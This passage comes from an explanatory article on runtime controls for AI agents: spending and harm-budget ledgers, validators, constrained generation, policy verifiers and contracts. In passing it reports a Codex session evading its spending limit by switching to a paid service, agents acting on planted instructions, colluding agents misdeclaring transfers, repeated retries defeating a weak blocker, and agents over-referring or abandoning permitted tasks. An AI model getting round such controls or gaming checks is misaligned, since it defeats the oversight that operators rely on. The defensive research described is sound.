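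All payments go through a gateway, which recognizes a repeated request by its identifier and doesn't pay it twice. A quarantined unit becomes available again only if the gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and never will. To ensure this, the gateway moves to a new generation number and rejects any new request with an old number. It may still complete a request it accepted before the change, so the unit for that request stays charged.

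### The price in availability

Staying within the budget sometimes means refusing payments the company could afford. Suppose one unassigned unit is left and the network splits in two. Neither side can find out whether the other has spent the unit, so if both are allowed to spend it, the company may exceed its budget. Zhu and Wang show that somebody has to assign the unit to one side beforehand, and the other side then has to refuse payments even if the unit is never used.

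If a shop divided a budget of 100 refunds equally among ten machines, a machine that had made its ten refunds would refuse the eleventh during an outage, even if the other 90 were available elsewhere. A branch that never regains contact may refuse forever. If the gateway can't establish what happened to a request, the budget unit for it also remains unusable.

The guarantee depends on nine assumptions, and earlier cases show how some of them could fail. Agents must be able to pay only through the gateway, but one Codex session got around its limit by switching to a paid service. The gateway must also be able to enforce a maximum charge for each action, but OpenAI's customers reported a bill far above the maximum they had set.

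Zhu and Wang's evidence consists of proofs under these assumptions, automated searches through small versions of the protocol, and tests in which they crashed processes that stored records in SQLite databases. The checks, none of which used live agents, also detected a deliberately faulty version that returned budget after a timeout.

### A budget for possible harm

A company may worry more about the losses its agents could cause than about what they spend on model calls. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) applies reservation to losses that would remain after every refund and cancellation. In its example, a company has fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, and tolerates $250,000 of such exposure a day. When a supplier announces a price rise, all the agents decide to buy at once. Each order is within its own limit, but the total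 is far more than the company would have approved.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger reserves part of each purchase's value before the agent can make the purchase. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but in one case in twenty it loses more than 52%. The ledger therefore reserves 52%, or $26,000 for a purchase of $50,000. Nine such purchases reserve $234,000. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, which is over budget, so the ledger refuses it. A purchase of $30,000 would still fit, because it needs only $15,600. The ledger checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company in a single step, so two agents can't reserve the same money.

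In 300 simulated runs with limits only on individual agents and orders, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance every time, and its exposure averaged 2.4 times that tolerance. With a thousand agents, exposure was 48 times the tolerance. With the ledger, no run exceeded the tolerance, and exposure averaged about 48% of it. This 48% follows from the settings, because a full ledger reserves 52% of the purchases' value and the average loss is 25% of that value, or about 48% of the amount reserved.

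Splitting a large order into small ones didn't defeat the ledger, because the small orders reserved the same total. Attackers who tried to move $1.5 million this way got all of it past the individual limits, but only $459,000 past the ledger. Stopping the fleet once losses reached the tolerance worked less well. When losses were detected 50 time steps late, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance.

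The ledger also allowed only 14% of the purchases prompted by the price rise. Once the budget was used up, routine purchases had to wait for the next period.

### When the declared effects are wrong

The ledger guarantees only that the reserved amounts stay within the budget. Actual losses can still exceed it if the reservations are too small.

| Problem | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
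| None | 0% |
| The ledger reserves half the correct amount | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers are declared refundable | 77% |
| The event that triggers the purchases also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |

The last problem is especially hard to avoid, because the event that makes many agents buy at once may also make their purchases harder to undo. In the example with nine purchases, the average loss would be $337,500, but the ledger would show only $234,000 reserved. Raising the reservations helps only if the system reacts almost at once. When the system took five time steps to notice a 50-step burst, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance.

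To prevent false declarations, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a trusted registry that identifies an action from the tool and the request, not the agent's description. If the registry can't identify an action, the ledger charges the highest rate that could apply. People still have to enter the correct effects in the registry, and a mistake there would cause the same ledger errors as a false declaration. Reserving too much is safer than reserving too little because operators can see that the ledger is blocking work. But when the ledger reserved four times the correct amount, only 5% of the proposed purchases by value went through.

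Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the ledger in simulation, without live agents. They also analysed 38,452 recorded agent runs to test whether agents tend to act alike. When different agents encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. This supports the idea of a shared trigger but does not show how well the ledger would price the resulting losses.

Reserving and confirming an amount took a median of 2.6 microseconds across the three levels. That test kept the ledger in one machine's memory, with no protection against crashes. A permanent ledger would have to write every reservation to disk, and one shared among several machines would have to allow either overspending or refusals of affordable actions, a tradeoff Zhu and Wang describe.

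## Checking what an agent does versus steering it

A ledger that blocks a purchase prevents a loss, but blocking alone doesn't lead the agent to a better purchase. Most of the systems described so far both block actions and advise the model on what to do instead. Unlike the advice, the block works even if the model ignores it.

### Changing a distribution or cutting it down

For a given prompt, a model produces each possible output y with some probability π(y). Guidance changes the prompt and so gives the model a different distribution. A pure validator leaves π as it is and decides only what passes. If V is the set of outputs it accepts, and the harness sends the original prompt again after every rejection, then each y in V ends up as the accepted output with probability

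π(y) / π(V)

where π(V) is the chance that a single attempt passes. This is the original distribution restricted to V.

Suppose a customer deserves €30 for a damaged item in an €80 order. The figures below are invented.

| Proposed refund | Model alone | With an €80 limit | With the hint "the damaged item cost €30" | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | 40% | 67% | 85% | 89% |
| €80 | 20% | 33% | 10% | 11% |
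| €90 | 40% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The limit rules out the €90 refund, but €30 is still twice as likely as €80. The hint changes that ratio but leaves a 5% chance of the €90 refund.

On average, the harness needs 1/π(V) attempts to get an accepted output, or about 1.7 in the second column. If the model never proposes anything in V, no number of attempts is enough. If the validator makes mistakes and passes y with probability a(y), the accepted outputs are distributed in proportion to π(y) × a(y).

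*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes instructions in a prompt as "a shift in distribution over possible execution paths, not an enforcement". It also distinguishes checks that every action must pass through from checks that the agent chooses to call. An agent can skip a voluntary check, so offering a validator as an optional tool gives no guarantee, however accurate the validator is.

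### The mixed cases

A retry that includes an error message combines validation with guidance. So does the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which blocks a forbidden action and returns structured feedback. Even a bare refusal usually guides the model somewhat, because it stays in the conversation and influences the next proposal. To preserve the model's original distribution over proposals, the harness would have to delete both the refused call and the refusal from the conversation.

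Unlike a validator, constrained generation acts while the model is writing. Before the model generates each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the required format and rescales the rest. This rules out forbidden outputs, as a perfect validator would, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the permitted ones.

Suppose a model starts its reply with "refund" 90% of the time and with "escalate" 10% of the time. After "refund", it writes an amount within the limit only 10% of the time. If a validator rejects refunds over the limit and the model retries from scratch, 9% of attempts are acceptable refunds and 10% are escalations, so escalations make up 53% of accepted replies. A constrained generator that permits only amounts within the limit doesn't affect how often the model chooses each first word, so 90% of replies are refunds. It needs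 no retries, but it turns many excessive refunds into smaller ones that the model would rarely have proposed.

### Refusals that need no cooperation

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) says instructions are enough for many routine, low-stakes tasks. It objects to relying on them elsewhere mainly because an attacker can add text to the agent's context and lead the model to act as if the usual rules don't apply. A check that runs outside the model doesn't process that text as instructions.

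*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites figures from a study of a proxy that controls which tools an agent can find. When the prompt was the only control, agents made unauthorized calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. A list of permitted tools in the prompt lowered this to between 4.0% and 37.0%, and filtering the tools outside the model lowered it to zero. The zero follows from the design, provided agents can't reach the tools another way. Filtering also changes what the model sees, so this is another case that mixes checking with steering.

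A validator can guarantee only what its rules cover and what it can observe of the agent's actions. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules for coding agents inside the operating system, where it can detect a forbidden file change even if the agent hides it in a script. The system still missed 26 of 114 rule-breaking traces in a test, largely because a model had translated some written rules too narrowly. Revising the rules once using the failed cases raised detection from 77% to 95%, but this was measured on the same traces, so the rate on new ones may be lower.

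The same test measured how much adding an explanation to a refusal helps an agent return to compliance. One ActPlane rule, for example, blocks a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit, and its explanation includes an instruction to run them. The researchers replayed each trace, let the agent continue for up to five steps, and had a model judge whether it returned to compliance.

| Result | With explanations | With generic denials |
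|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 88 of 114 | 86 of 114 |
| Agent then complied | 86 of 114 | 27 of 114 |
| Harmless traces wrongly disrupted | 18 of 76 | 1 of 76 |

Detection was almost the same, so nearly all of the difference in compliance comes from guidance. The 27 doesn't mean that every other violation succeeded, because an agent whose commit fails and which never runs the tests has done no harm but still hasn't followed the rule. Some of the gap may also come from rules that only notify the agent without blocking anything, which make up two thirds of the clauses in the larger collection the sample came from.

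Explanations also disrupted 17 additional harmless traces, mostly under rules that were too broad. A convincing explanation of a wrong rule can lead an agent away from correct work.

### A schema that removed the wrong calls

*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) gives a clear example of instructions failing where constrained generation succeeded. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, 100 programming problems and one tool, `run_tests`, for submitting its code. The model often tried to call the function it was supposed to write. For example, when asked to write a password checker, it called `check_password_strength`, a tool that didn't exist.

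| Interface | Wrong calls per 100 problems |
|---|---|
| Short tool description | 23 |
| Longer description with a warning and an example | 22 |
| Instruction to reason first, then call `run_tests` | 59 |
| Official template for the model | 22 |
| Official template with a strict schema | 0 |

The longer description stated that the tool was not the function the model had to write. The instruction to reason first made the confusion much worse. The strict schema constrained generation so that the model could not write a call to an unavailable tool. Compared with the official template alone, it raised the number of problems on which the model ran a valid test from 73 to 97, and the number the model solved from 44 to 61.

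A pure validator would probably have done worse here, because it would have blocked the wrong calls without getting right ones. Wang and Sang reran the 23 problems with wrong calls under the same settings, and the model made a wrong call on all 23 again. The settings removed nearly all randomness from its choice of words, so blind retries would mostly have repeated the rejected call.

Guidance also backfired with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. A prompt that showed a wrong call next to a correct one increased the number of recognizable calls from 52 to 64 per 100 problems, but none of them named the right tool, and the model solved 13 problems instead of 15. Larger models follow instructions better, but the effect of guidance can still be hard to predict. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites two studies of instruction files for coding agents. One found that they cut running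 time by 28%, and the other found that they lowered task success and raised costs by more than 20%.

The zero in the table depends on both the model and its interface. The strict schema doesn't retrain the model, so the confusion can return when a developer moves the model to software without constrained generation. The framework Wang and Sang used for training lacked this feature. The schema also doesn't check whether the arguments are sensible, so a refund agent could still call the refund tool with the wrong amount.

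They distinguish this suppression from masking, where the model writes a call but the software fails to recognize it. With one mismatched interface, the server reported no tool calls from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, although 80 of its 100 replies contained text in the form of a call. In a customer-service test with a smaller Qwen model, repairing the interface raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636.

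Masking could mislead a company that tests an agent for forbidden actions. If the software misses the agent's calls, the log shows no forbidden actions, and a routine software update may later let the calls through. Keeping the model's raw replies would expose masked calls but not suppressed ones, which the model never writes. To find those, the company also has to test the model without the constraint, in an environment where wrong calls do no harm.

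### A guide for the whole workflow

The strongest case for steering comes from *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026). In its system, a model turns a company's written policy into a graph of steps, and people then check the graph. Each step has a condition that must hold before the agent moves on. For example, if a customer's picture messages fail, the agent has to check the phone service first, then mobile data, and then the messaging settings.

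Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation and does the following.

1. It updates the list of the customer's open requests.
2. For each request, it starts from the saved position in the graph and moves forward past every step whose condition the conversation satisfies.
3. It stops at the first unsatisfied step and tells the agent what to do next.

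Ordinary code stores the positions and tracks which database changes the verifier has authorized. Facts about eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them, so a customer's claim isn't enough.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on the three domains of τ²-bench, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. They compared it with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, in which a model checks each proposed database change and gives advice when it refuses one. They measured the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

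| Domain | Tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard is statistically clear only in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with about 4% to 5% in the other two domains. Many telecom repairs also take place on the customer's phone, so the agent can break the procedure by giving the wrong instruction. PolicyGuard doesn't check that instruction because it doesn't change the database. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent on airline tasks, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both reached 78%.

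A theorem in the paper gives the exact coverage a verifier needs. A step is a first deviation if the session could still have followed the policy before it but no longer can afterwards. A perfect verifier with binding refusals keeps every session compliant if and only if it runs before every possible first deviation. It blocks each one it checks, but if it misses one, the agent can take that step, and no later check can undo it.

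This is a theorem about validation, since a pure validator that reviewed every message and tool call would meet its conditions. It gives a reason to check more than database changes, but it doesn't show that an agent needs steering. PolicyGuide doesn't meet those conditions, because the agent can take several steps between checks and may ignore the advice.

### What the guide's parts contribute

Kang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions on smaller sets of 40 tasks for retail and telecom, using the same measure as before.

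| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the policy text, no graph | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Full PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Giving the agent the graph helped little, and in retail it did considerable harm. Without the graph, the verifier wasn't much use either in retail and telecom. So it seems to matter that something outside the agent tracks where each request stands. But the experiment didn't test the advice and the blocking of unauthorized changes separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

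PolicyGuide's blocking is weak. It removes the first unauthorized change after each customer message, then switches this protection off until the next message. In a stress test with scripted agents, it caught every first attempt, but all 130 calls went through when the agents repeated a blocked change ten times. If PolicyGuide ran the refund agent, a second attempt at an unauthorized €90 refund would succeed. The protection also fails if the verifier crashes. Kang and colleagues describe the system as advisory and suggest adding deterministic monitors for rules that code can express.

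The rest depends on the verifier's judgement. Of 160 telecom runs with the verifier, 142 reached the right outcome, compared with 79 for the agent alone. However, 52 of those 142 violated a required step or the required order. In 10 of the 18 failures, the verifier sent the customer to a human although the policy offered a repair. The verifier cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task, and conversations took more than five times as long.

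PolicyGuide was somewhat better at resisting customers who lied about their eligibility. These customers obtained a forbidden change in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide, compared with 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20.0% with the agent alone. Each system faced 80 attempts, so the gap between the two guards is only three successful attacks.

### A contract that leaves the route open

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, takes the opposite approach. A contract there has five parts:

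b = (C, I, A, V, G)

C is the context, including who is asking and what evidence the agent needs. I is the request, A is the set of acceptable outcomes, and V is the procedure that grades the session. G contains the limits on time, cost and tool use, and any absolute prohibitions. Any outcome in A satisfies the contract, which requires no particular sequence of tool calls. For the refund agent, A could contain a justified refund, a justified refusal and a referral to a person. The agent could look up either the order or the delivery first.

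Many agent tests replay recorded tool results in a fixed order, so an agent that makes two harmless lookups in the opposite order receives the wrong data and fails. Song instead chooses each result based on the call's arguments and the state of the simulated session. A developer can then rewrite the agent's prompt and test the agent against the same contract.

A contract that lets an agent choose its own steps needs strict rules about evidence. For example, if the payments database times out, the agent must not conclude that the customer has not yet received a refund. When required evidence is missing or out of date, the agent passes only if it says it cannot decide or refers the case to a person. To keep an agent from passing by referring every case, Song also counts the referred cases it should have settled itself.

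The model proposes actions, and software outside the model authorizes and carries them out. The paper illustrates the method with a small test suite and an invented review-approval workflow. It contains no controlled experiment, so it has no experimental results to compare with PolicyGuide's.

A contract should prescribe steps only when the steps are themselves obligations. An identity check must come before a refund, and a contract that checked only the payments database would miss a refund made without one. Song's grading procedure covers the whole session, so it could include such a rule. The order of two lookups usually doesn't matter, and prescribing it would only cause false rejections. Kang and colleagues count only one requirement about the order of steps among the 28 in the retail policy, so there is little reason to hold an agent to a fixed path there.

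### Separating instructions from enforcement

The main experiments on the two contract frameworks described earlier cannot show whether enforcement helped. Ye and Tan distinguish "soft enforcement", meaning messages about the remaining budget, from "hard enforcement" by an external monitor, but their main experiment changed both at once. Bhardwaj's main experiment compared more guidance with less and did not block anything.

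Comparing four groups of agents would separate the two influences. The same validator runs in every group, but in two groups it only records what it would have blocked. The percentages are invented and are the share of tasks completed without a violation.

| | Validator only records | Validator blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules not in the prompt | 40% | 55% |
| Rules in the prompt | 60% | 65% |

In this example, instructions alone add 20 points and blocking alone adds 15. Blocking adds only 5 points for agents that already have the rules. An experiment with just the top-left and bottom-right groups would show a 25-point gain from the contract but could not separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of blocking.

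All four groups need the same limits on attempts and tokens, since extra attempts can raise success without any contract. Refusals should not include explanations, because an explanation is guidance. Researchers could measure the effect of explanations separately by adding two groups that receive them with refusals. They should also count both the violations that agents propose and those that take effect. A perfect validator blocks every violation whatever the model does, so only the number of proposed violations shows whether the model's behaviour has changed.

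Several 2026 studies used parts of this design. The ActPlane test kept enforcement the same and varied the explanations. The proxy study compared filtering with weaker and stronger instructions. In the SOPBench test of ContrAgent, one group had the written procedure in the prompt and another had the monitor, but no group had both.

The group with both instructions and a monitor matters because their effects may not simply add up. If long instructions make an agent give up on permitted tasks, a monitor that only blocks calls cannot make it resume them. A company with a reliable monitor might then do better to shorten its instructions.
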